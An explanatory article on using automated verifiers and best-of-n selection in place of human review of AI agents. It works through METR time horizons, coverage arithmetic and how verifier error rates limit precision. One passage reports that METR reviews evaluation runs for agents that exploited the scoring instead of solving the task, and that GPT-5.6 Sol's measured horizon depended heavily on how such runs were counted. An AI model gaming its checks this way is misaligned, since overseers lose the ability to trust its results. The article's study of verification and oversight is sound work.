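# Automated verifiers and best-of-n selection as substitutes for human review of AI agents

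## What would an automated check have to do to replace a human reviewer?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Agents are unreliable, and the same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person inspects the work before anyone uses it, but an agent can often produce work faster than a person can read it.

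Another safeguard is to let the agent attempt the task several times and have a program pick which attempt to keep. If the program picks reliably, the user gets dependable work that nobody had to read. Software is the simplest case, because programmers write automatic tests for their code anyway.

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for shipping, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent searches the shop's code, edits some files and produces a patch, which is a set of proposed changes to the code. One complete attempt, together with its result, is a run (research papers also say "rollout" or "trajectory"). The developer has the agent make five runs, each starting from a fresh copy of the code and without access to the others. A script then applies each patch separately and runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that call a piece of the code and compare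 its output with the expected output. One patch breaks the checkout page, two leave the double charge in place, and the remaining two pass every test. The script delivers the shorter of those two, and the developer has not read any of the five patches.

The tests serve as a verifier, meaning any automated procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a run. Other verifiers include proof checkers, which confirm that each step of a formal mathematical proof follows from earlier ones; reward models, which developers train to predict a run's correctness or quality as a score; and LLM judges, language models prompted to decide whether a run is correct or which of several is best. Best-of-n selection means making n runs of one task, five in the shop's case, and delivering the one that the verifier ranks highest. A verifier that only accepts or rejects needs a rule for ties, such as "take the shorter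 patch", and a rule for when nothing passes. The sensible rule when nothing passes is abstention, which means delivering nothing and returning the task to a person.

This works only if at least one of the five patches is right and the tests can distinguish it from the wrong ones. Whether any patch is right depends on how hard the task is for the agent, and there is a well-known way to measure that.

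### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's ability by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours measure the tasks' difficulty, but the agent usually works several times faster than the person.

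To get the curve, METR needs tasks of known length. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate instead, because this method did not produce a usable number. The agent then attempts each task several times, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

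The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task, the agent's predicted chance of success is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the fraction equals one half. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, with larger values giving a steeper fall around h. If β is small, the agent also fails now and then on tasks much shorter than h. METR explains in a note on its statistical model that the fit finds the h and β that make the agent's record of passes and failures most probable. The fit gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, so that twenty near-copies do not count as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

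Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at rate p = (50% horizon) × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, so anyone who knows an agent's 50% and 80% horizons can work out β and then the rest of the curve.

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded the first published horizons for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 0.18, which implies that 1/β is about 1.23. With that value, the formula gives a horizon of about nine minutes at 90% and a little under four at 95%. At 99% it is 137 × (0.0101)^1.23, or roughly half a minute. By this estimate, a user who wanted GPT-5 to be right 99 times in 100 without anyone checking its work could have trusted it with tasks that take a person about thirty seconds.

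That last figure is an extrapolation. METR does not report a 99% horizon, and it gives its reasons. To measure one it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. The result would also swing with small choices of method, or with a handful of broken tasks. (METR does expect horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend over time to those at 50% and 80%, which is a claim about growth and leaves the level open.)

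The extrapolation gives an implausible result for a later model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's analysis implies an 80% horizon of somewhat over an hour. If the 80% horizon is 70 minutes, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. So a model with five times GPT-5's 50% horizon would be worse than GPT-5 where near-certainty matters. METR's note suggests a reason. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and the logistic curve can only fit such failures by becoming flatter everywhere. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, a strictly better record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost doubled. One alternative in the same note caps success at 99.5% even on trivial tasks. If an agent's true cap were below 99%, it would have no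 99% horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian find a further problem with short tasks. They estimate from the data how difficulty for AI systems rises with the time a task takes humans, and find that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The line from GPT-5's 80% horizon down to its supposed 99% horizon of half a minute passes through this flat stretch. The half-minute figure therefore deserves little weight, though it suggests that the dependable range is very much shorter than the 50% range.

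The GPT-5 figures are also old. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January on a larger set of tasks, and in March it corrected a fitting error that had made every curve slightly too flat. A bigger revision came on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. This fits the older figure rather well, because going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to a 40-hour week takes a little over four doublings, or fifteen months, which is about the time that had passed.

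Estimates of the time horizon at an 80% success rate differ widely. Faisal cites a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about real work. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly five and eleven hours. Some of this gap is expected, because METR's original tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can score, while most jobs are messier. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added some open-ended tasks, and models are still weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

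None of these lengths is precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the old suite had few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guesses. By May, METR was warning that it could not measure reliably beyond 16 hours. The new suite can measure longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are also estimates. The rate of growth is better established than any single length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. However, a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

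The gap between the horizons matters more here than their exact lengths. An agent that succeeds on half of its week-long tasks does a lot of useful work, mixed with an equal amount of useless work. (The half is an average, and may include tasks that the agent always solves and others that it never does.) Without a way to tell the successful runs from the failed ones, a user can only assign tasks short enough to trust the agent unchecked. Until now, human reviewers have mostly done this sorting.

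### What the reviewer does

Sorting is only part of that job, though. Go back to the shop, and suppose that the developer does read the patches after all. She does at least five things:

1. She judges whether a patch is correct: whether it stops the double charge and leaves everything else working.
2. She chooses among the patches that are. One changes four lines in the checkout code and another rewrites the whole shipping module, and she may have good reasons to want the small change today.
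3. She notices if the agent has misread the request, or if the request was mistaken to begin with. Perhaps the customers who paid twice had orders coming from two warehouses, the company meant to charge for both parcels, and the real fault was a page that showed only one of the charges. In that case all five patches solve the wrong problem.
4. She learns the system. Having read the patch, she knows how the shop works out shipping, and she will want to know it the next time something breaks at night.
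5. She takes responsibility. If the change costs the company money, there is somebody who approved it, who can explain why, and who has the authority to undo it.

Best-of-n selection takes n runs and returns one or none. It can therefore stand in for a reviewer in judging correctness and choosing among options, the parts of the job that end in a verdict on a run or a ranking of several. The substitution claim is that selection can replace a reviewer in these two parts, for a given kind of task and under certain conditions.

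To replace a human reviewer in judging correctness, an automated verifier must meet two conditions. First, the precision of the system's output, meaning the share of delivered runs that are correct, must be at least as high as it would be among work the reviewer approves. This standard is below perfection because reviewers make mistakes, and it depends on who would review the work and how closely. Second, the verifier must abstain rarely enough that handling the returned tasks doesn't use up the time saved, since a verifier that rejects everything delivers no bad patches but can't replace a reviewer.

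To choose among correct runs, a verifier must also score whatever makes one correct run better than another. Ordinary tests do not measure this. Both surviving patches in the shop example passed every test, and the script picked the shorter one because of its tie rule. If the developer wanted a small change because a colleague was about to replace the shipping module, the script got the right answer by luck.

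More runs will not reveal a misreading if the mistake lies in the request, since every run starts from the same words, and tests based on the same misunderstanding will pass the same wrong patches. Automated selection also doesn't help anyone understand the code or make anyone answerable for it. There may be other ways to catch misreadings, keep developers informed and assign responsibility. The agent could restate the request and wait for confirmation before it starts. The developer could study the shipping code outside of patch review. A company can accept liability for goods that no employee inspected individually, and might do the same for code. But each of these alternatives needs its own argument, because a verifier's accuracy at picking patches is not evidence for any of them.

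Reviewers do more than judge results and choose among them, which makes it harder to defend the bolder claim that human review will survive only where work is hard to verify. Defenders of that claim have to show that, where work is easy to verify, misread requests, lost understanding and unclear responsibility either do little harm or can be handled with less effort than reading every result.

Even for judging correctness, an automated check may replace only part of human review. METR's suite is well suited to automated scoring, because specialists wrote the tasks so that a program could score them. Yet after an evaluation, METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for runs in which an agent exploited the scoring instead of solving the task. Several people then check the flagged runs before the scores become final. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that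 the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted such runs. METR's reviewers read far less than if they went through every run, but METR still needs their review before it publishes the horizons.

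## How far can repeated attempts take an agent if the verifier is perfect?

If the shop's tests accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one, the developer would get a correct patch whenever at least one run produced one. Real tests sometimes accept wrong patches and reject correct ones, so they can at best match this success rate on the same runs.

Let p be the single-run success rate, the chance that one run of a given task is correct. One run then fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, two runs both fail with probability (1 − p)², and n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Coverage is the chance that at least one of the n runs is correct (papers also write it as pass@n), so

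coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent is right half the time (p = 50%), each extra run halves the chance that every run fails. Two runs give 75% coverage, four give 94%, and seven give 99.2%. Harder tasks need many more runs. To reach 99% coverage, an agent needs three runs if p is 80%, 44 if p is 10%, and 459 if p is 1%.

The formula assumes that runs are independent. Although each run starts with the same model and the same files, runs soon diverge in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, with tests that decide whether a patch resolves each issue. Two runs of the same agent on the same issue typically diverged within the first 1% of their length, even when the model was set to pick the likeliest token (a word fragment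 that the model writes one at a time) at every step. With that setting, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on an issue from the web framework Django matched for 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The first run produced a patch that broke the program's syntax, and the second produced a correct fix.

A bigger problem is that the formula applies to a single task. Setting p to an average over many tasks, such as "50%", assumes that every task has the same p.

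### What an average of 50% hides

METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks near its 50% horizon, which take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To see what this does to coverage, give the three groups success rates of 1, 0 and 0.5. The average is still 50%.

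| Runs per task | Coverage if every task has p = 0.5 | Coverage if a third each have p = 1, 0.5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| no limit | 100% | 66.7% |

Eight runs raise the success rate from 50% to about 67%, and no number of further runs would raise it noticeably higher. Extra runs help only on the third of tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On another third, the agent would have succeeded the first time, and on the remaining third, every run fails.

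For a given average success rate, coverage from two or more runs is highest when all tasks are equally hard, and any spread in difficulty lowers it. This is because (1 − p)^n, the chance that all n runs fail, is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal tasks is larger than its value at the average p. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half gains nothing from repeated runs. That agent can have the same 50% horizon as one with an even chance on every task, so a user can't predict from a time horizon alone what repeated attempts will achieve.

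The value of 0.5 for the middle group is a guess, since METR reports only that results varied. If the success rates in that group were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of n failures in a row would be 1/(n + 1), and eight runs would bring total coverage to 63%. The exact spread within the middle group affects coverage less than the third with a success rate of zero does.

Those tasks may not all have a p of zero. METR normally makes six runs of each task, and an agent with a p of 39% would still fail all six about 5% of the time. Six failures are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any p up to about 39%. This bound applies to a single task, not to the whole group. If every task in the group had a p of 39%, only about one in twenty would have failed all six runs, and the group would be much smaller. It more plausibly contains many tasks the agent has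 no chance of completing and some it has a small chance of completing.

An experiment with a much weaker agent is consistent with this. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) records thousands of runs by a small coding model. On one set of 128 tasks, the agent failed 83 in all eight runs. Two slightly modified versions of the agent then made a combined eight more runs on each of those 83 tasks and solved seven at least once, leaving 76 unsolved after 16 runs. The seven successes may not be due to the modifications, because a task with a p of 10% goes unsolved through eight runs 43% of the time. If another eight runs solved the same fraction of GPT-5's "never" tasks, the 67% would rise by about three percentage points.

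Newer and stronger agents show the same three groups. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted security holes in 250 software projects and had eleven current agents try to find and repair them without knowing what kind they were. Each agent made four runs per task. The table below shows two of these agents alongside two older coding models, Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview, whose results over five runs on SWE-bench Verified come from Bjarnason and colleagues. In all four rows, a run counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's own tests, so those tests are a perfect verifier by definition. The last column shows the formula's result if every task were equally hard.

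| Agent | One run | Always solved | Mixed | Never solved | Actual coverage | Coverage if tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 4 runs | 64.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% | 27.2% | 72.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 4 runs | 67.1% | 52.8% | 26.4% | 20.8% | 79.2% | 98.8% |
| Devstral-2, 5 runs | 63.5% | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% | 76.2% | 99.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, 5 runs | 34.4% | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% | 52.9% | 87.9% |

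GPT-6 Astra is the most consistent of the eleven agents on the security tasks, so running it again helps little. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it by three points on a single run but by more than six after four. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper model, solves 57.6% of the tasks in one run and 73.6% in four, which puts it slightly above GPT-6 Astra. A user who can check results perfectly should therefore compare agents by coverage, the share of tasks solved in at least one run, and may prefer an erratic agent to a steady one with a better average.

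The pattern also appears outside code. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs each. Only 30.6% of the 876 model-task pairs had both successful and failed runs. If every run had had a 50% chance of success, the expected share would have been 75%.

### What do hundreds of runs add?

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested far more than four or five runs, though with models that are now obsolete. An agent built on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of issues that need changes to only one file. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. That put a cheap model ahead of the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. But if every issue had been equally hard, the formula would have given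 58% after only five attempts.

The same researchers sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalyzed those answers. On average, the model solved a problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Using each problem's measured success rate lowers that figure to 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

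More attempts can still solve some problems that a model almost never solves. Brown and colleagues report that coverage on these 128 problems rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, leaving two unsolved. The hundredfold increase in samples reduced the unsolved share elevenfold.

Coverage grows slowly because the easier tasks are solved early. After n runs, most tasks with a success rate p well above 1/n have been solved, and few of those well below it have. Ten times as many runs are needed to reach tasks with a p about ten times smaller, so further growth depends on how many tasks have a p close to zero. For a single task, the chance of remaining unsolved shrinks exponentially with n. But Iyengar proves that for a collection of tasks whose success rates near zero have a density proportional to p^(α − 1), the unsolved share shrinks only as n^(−α). If α is one half, halving the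 unsolved share takes four times as many runs. Brown and colleagues also fitted a power law, but to the logarithm of coverage, and it matched most of their curves well. For several models, coverage rose by a similar amount each time the number of samples grew tenfold.

The mathematics results call for some caution because MATH problems have short final answers, which a model can reach without a valid argument. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000, and much of that gain was probably luck. A working program is harder to guess, and no model in the Pythia family solved any problem from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, in 10,000 attempts. One agent run can take hours, so nobody is likely to make 10,000 of them, and the relevant figures are those for four to 250 runs.

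The ceiling may depend on the tasks as well as the agent, since different agents often fail on the same tasks. Iyengar found that 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues remained unresolved by all 175 submitted systems. This evidence differs from repeated runs because each system is a different agent with one attempt per issue, but it does show that changing the agent need not help. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual problems have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models would have added five points of coverage if their failures had been independent, but it added 1.6.

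Stronger agents overlap less in which of the security tasks they solve. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved. The three agents with the best single-run scores together solved 226 of the 250 tasks, compared with 198 for the best one alone, but some of that gain comes from making twelve runs instead of four. All eleven agents failed on the same 20 tasks.

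A newer model can also lower the number of unsolved tasks. In *FDE-Bench*, a benchmark of 136 tasks in configuring software for deployment, seven agents all failed on ten tasks that have known solutions. *FDE-Bench* (2026) also reports a separate trial in which Claude Opus 5 solved four of the ten. A finding that a task was never solved therefore applies only to the agents tested and the number of runs they were given.

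A few tasks are out of reach for reasons unrelated to skill. Safety filters stop some models from doing security work, and the security benchmark counts a refusal as a failure. Brown and colleagues found that one model fell short of 100% on a set of school mathematics problems because the answer key contained a wrong answer. More runs cannot correct the key, so a person has to check the task.

### Where do the unsolved tasks go?

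If a perfect verifier rejects all eight runs, the system can return the task to a person instead of giving the user a wrong result. A single unchecked run on each of 100 tasks near GPT-5's horizon would give the user 100 results, about 50 of them wrong and not marked as wrong. Eight runs per task with a perfect verifier, at the 67% ceiling, would give the user about 67 results, all correct, and a list of the about 33 tasks that still need doing.

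With a perfect verifier and only one run per task, the user would already get 50 correct results and no wrong ones, so all of the reliability comes from the verifier. The seven extra runs per task only increase the number of correct results, by 17.

An agent's behavior is a poor substitute for the verifier, at least in weak models. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, 93% of the small model's failed runs ended with the agent submitting a patch that the tests rejected. Time limits stopped only 0.4% of the failed runs. Without the tests, nearly all of these failures would have looked like finished work.

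With a perfect verifier, a user who wanted 99% reliability could give GPT-5 two-hour tasks instead of half-minute ones, because the verifier would reject every wrong result. But the user couldn't know in advance which tasks would yield a result.

Benchmark scores don't show this advantage because they count an abstention as a failure, just like a wrong answer. Iyengar's formula for the success of best-of-n selection does the same. For the shop, a wrong patch is much worse than an abstention. When the agent returns a task, the developer only spends the time she would have spent on it anyway, while a wrong patch can go on charging customers twice until somebody notices.

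If each of the same 100 tasks takes a person two hours, doing them all by hand takes 200 hours. If the agent runs each task once and a faultless human reviewer reads every result, she rejects 50, and people spend 100 hours redoing them, on top of her reading time. If the agent instead runs each task eight times and a perfect verifier checks the results, about 33 tasks are left for people to do, which takes about 67 hours, and nobody has to read the results to judge whether they are correct. The automated route saves both reviewing and redoing time, even though it leaves a third of the tasks undone.

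The saving is smaller when the tasks differ in length, because agents fail more often on long ones. If an agent attempts 50 ten-minute tasks and 50 four-hour tasks, and fails 5 of the short ones and 28 of the long ones, people still have to do 33 of the 100 tasks, which make up more than half of the total hours. The tasks the agent fails may also be the more difficult ones for people.

The user also has to decide when to stop trying. In the three-group example, one failure raises the chance that a task belongs to the third that never succeeds from 33% to 67%, because it rules out the tasks that always succeed and half of the mixed ones have succeeded. After three failures the chance is 89%, and a fourth run would succeed only about one time in eighteen. Real collections also contain tasks with a p of 10% or less, so late successes are somewhat more common than that. But in this example most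 of the benefit of repeated runs comes within the first four, and it is usually better to give a task that has failed that often to a person.

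## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes?

Real tests make two kinds of mistake. In the shop example, they might reject a correct patch because one test checks for the exact wording of an old error message, or accept a wrong patch because no test covers an order that ships in two parcels. The true-accept rate t is the share of correct runs that a verifier accepts, and the false-accept rate f is the share of wrong runs that it accepts. (In the earlier formula for time horizons, t was the length of a task.) A perfect verifier has t = 1 and f = 0.

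A verifier that rejects a correct run usually wastes only computing time, since the agent can try again. Accepting a wrong run is worse, because the user receives a result that looks exactly like a correct one.

### How reliable can the delivered runs be?

An agent completes a task correctly in a single run with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct run with probability t and a wrong run with probability f. A run is therefore correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p), so the verifier accepts a run with probability s = tp + f(1 − p).

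Suppose the system makes runs one after another and delivers the first one that the verifier accepts. The kth run is delivered and correct if the verifier rejects the k − 1 runs before it and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) × a. Adding these probabilities up over N runs gives a geometric series, and its sum is

success after N runs = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves that the same formula holds if the system makes all N runs first and picks an accepted one at random. This is equivalent to putting the runs in a random order and taking the first accepted one.

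The first factor, a/s, is the precision, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one run, which approaches 1 as N grows. On a single task, more runs therefore raise the chance that the user gets a result, but not the chance that a returned result is right.

Suppose half of an agent's runs are correct (p = 0.5), and the verifier accepts 90% of correct runs (t = 0.9) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.1). The system then returns a correct, accepted result 45% of the time with one run, 84% with four, and never more than 90%, however many runs it makes. Reducing f to 0.01 raises that limit to 98.9%. Error rates of t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 are realistic for an LLM judge. *AgentSynth* (2025) describes a stress test that took successful runs of agents operating a computer and altered the results. The judge accepted 94% of the harmless variants and 12% of the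 near misses, such as a file saved under an almost correct name.

The false-accept rate needed for a given precision can be calculated using odds. If a fraction p of all runs are correct, and the verifier accepts a fraction t of correct runs and f of incorrect ones, then the odds that an accepted run is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f. A precision of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. If the agent is right half the time, the odds start at 1 to 1, so t must be 99 times f. If it is right one time in ten, they start at 1 to 9, so t must be 891 times f. With t = 0.9, f can be at most about 0.9% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

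| Single-run success rate | Highest f for 90% precision | Highest f for 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | no verifier needed | 8.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.009% |

The less often an agent succeeds, the better its verifier has to be. An agent that solves a task once in a hundred runs will solve it eventually, but if its verifier accepts one in a hundred wrong runs, about half the runs it accepts will be wrong.

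Because only the ratio of t to f matters for precision, a user can get more reliable results by making the verifier stricter and running the agent more times. A strict verifier that rejects half of all correct runs but accepts only one wrong run in 200 has a precision of 99% at p = 0.5. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that the average number of runs until the first acceptance is 1/s, which is about four for the strict verifier and two for the one with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Doubling the computation to cut errors from one in ten to one in a hundred would often be worthwhile. Extra runs don't help on tasks where the verifier rejects every correct solution, as the test for the old error message might, because they can then only add wrong deliveries.

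*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares several LLM judges with human labels on two sets of runs by a small web-browsing agent. The paper's own judge writes a list of success criteria from the task alone, then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and uses them to score the run. It accepted 1% of the wrong runs in one set and 8% in the other, and rejected about a third of the correct runs in both. Two older judges, in their original versions, accepted between 22% and 60% of the wrong runs.

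If half the agent's runs were correct (p = 0.5), the new judge's rates would give a precision of 98.6% on the first set and 90% on the second. But the reported scores imply that only about one run in six was correct on the second set, so more than a third of the runs the judge accepted there were wrong, even with a false-accept rate of 8%. The 1% false-accept rate on the first set comes from only about 60 wrong runs, too few to show that the true rate is so low.

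The human labels also had errors. When annotators for the second set saw the judge's reasons, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a run had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the judge, but others had probably missed a failure that it caught. A verifier that only has to match a human reviewer may therefore not need to reach 99%.

### Why more runs can lower precision

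The limit a/s applies to one task. Over a collection of tasks, precision can fall as the number of runs rises. The earlier example had three equal groups of tasks, with success rates of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a perfect verifier. If the verifier instead has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on every task, the formula gives these results for 100 tasks.

| Runs per task | Correct deliveries | Wrong deliveries | Returned to a person | Precision |
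|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 90% |
| 2 | 55.5 | 8.8 | 35.7 | 86% |
| 4 | 61.5 | 14.6 | 24.0 | 81% |
| 8 | 63.2 | 22.3 | 14.5 | 74% |
| no limit | 63.3 | 36.7 | 0 | 63% |

Going from one run to eight raises correct deliveries from 45 to 63, but also raises wrong ones from 5 to 22. Most of the wrong ones come from tasks the agent never solves. The verifier has a 10% chance of accepting each run of such a task, and a 57% chance of accepting at least one run out of eight. With enough runs, the system never abstains and delivers a wrong result for every task the agent can't do.

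A verifier with f = 0.01 would do much better, but eight runs would still lower its precision from 98.9% to 95.7%. To keep 99% precision over eight runs in this example, f would have to be about 0.002, even though 0.009 is enough for a task with even odds of success.

An acceptance is less reliable the more runs of the task the verifier has already rejected. In the example with f = 0.1, if the verifier accepts the first run, that run is correct 90% of the time. If it rejects three runs and accepts the fourth, the fourth is correct only 42% of the time. After seven rejections, an accepted eighth run is correct 7% of the time, because nearly all the tasks still open by then are ones the agent can't solve.

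The system could therefore reduce wrong deliveries by making all eight runs and delivering an accepted one only if the verifier accepts at least two. In the example, this lowers wrong deliveries from 22 to 9 and reduces correct deliveries by less than one, so precision rises from 74% to 87%. The number of tasks that go back to a person rises from 14 to about 28.

The improvement depends on the verifier's errors varying from run to run. Suppose the average false-accept rate is still 10%, but the verifier accepts every wrong run on a tenth of the tasks and no wrong runs on the rest. This could happen if a test were missing and all the wrong patches made the mistake it should have caught. Eight runs would then give 65 correct deliveries and 5 wrong ones, a precision of 93%, slightly better than with one run. Additional runs would do no harm, but requiring two acceptances would hardly help, because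 if one wrong patch passes on a task, all the other wrong patches on that task pass too.

Real tests seem to fall between these two cases. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests problems against the few tests the contests publish. The false-accept rate was zero on most problems and high on a few.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the overall effect of verifier errors on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with a few tests, which served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. Poor tests on some exercises caused much of the error. On 70 of the 150 exercises analyzed, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the verifier's tests were correct. The share of wrong programs among those delivered rose with the number of attempts.

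The same experiments show that repeated attempts can't always make up for a weak model. If a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than the share of a weak model's accepted programs that are correct, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it gets. This was true of several models in the experiments when compared with GPT-4o, which was then among the strongest. The models are old, but the limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any pair of agents that share a verifier.

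Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are best when delivering a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost between zero and eight points, and delivering nothing scored zero. Computing time carried no penalty. When a wrong program lost four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

To explain the low number, the researchers built a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B's results. In it, 58% of the exercises are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the other 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. When the success formula is applied to each group, the first attempt adds 56 correct deliveries and 11 wrong ones per 100 exercises, the second adds 8.5 and 6.1, and the third adds 2.8 and 3.9. If a wrong delivery does as much harm as a correct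 one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is ten times the good, the same analysis implies that almost none of the language models should attempt the exercises at all.

This result varies between models. The share of wrong deliveries rose only slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so they could make many more attempts worthwhile when a wrong delivery did little harm. The researchers found no clear reason for the difference. The amount of harm also depends on the work. A wrong patch that keeps charging the shop's customers twice may do far more than four times as much harm as a correct one does good, while a wrong suggestion that the user notices at once may do almost none.

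### Does it help to pick the highest score?

If the verifier scores runs instead of only accepting or rejecting them, the system usually delivers the run with the highest score. Iyengar shows that as the number of runs grows, the precision of this method approaches the precision of runs at the very top of the score range.

The top-scoring run can be more or less likely to be correct than the average accepted run. For example, a judge might score runs from 0 to 10 and accept those above 5, of which 90% are correct. If most of the wrong runs it accepts score 6 or 7, almost all the runs scoring 10 will be correct, and picking the top score is a good idea. But the judge may give a 10 to some polished wrong answers. In that case, more runs give the agent more chances to produce one, and the top-scoring run may be less likely to be correct than a random accepted run.

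Picking the answer with the highest verifier score can work better or worse than simpler selection methods. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many judges and reward models, on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 attempts per problem. A random pick from the answers that LLM judges accepted was correct about 81% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when using a single judge call per answer.

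A system that always delivers the highest-scoring run also never abstains. In the three-group example, it would deliver a wrong result for all 33 tasks that the agent can't solve. A user who cares about precision therefore needs to set a minimum score and treat a task as unsolved if no run reaches it.

### Why more judges may add little

If one LLM judge makes too many mistakes, one remedy is to ask several and take a majority vote. In theory, nine independent judges, each with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, would together accept 99.9% of correct runs and only about one in 1,100 wrong runs. That rate of wrong acceptances would meet the 0.1% limit for an agent that succeeds one time in ten.

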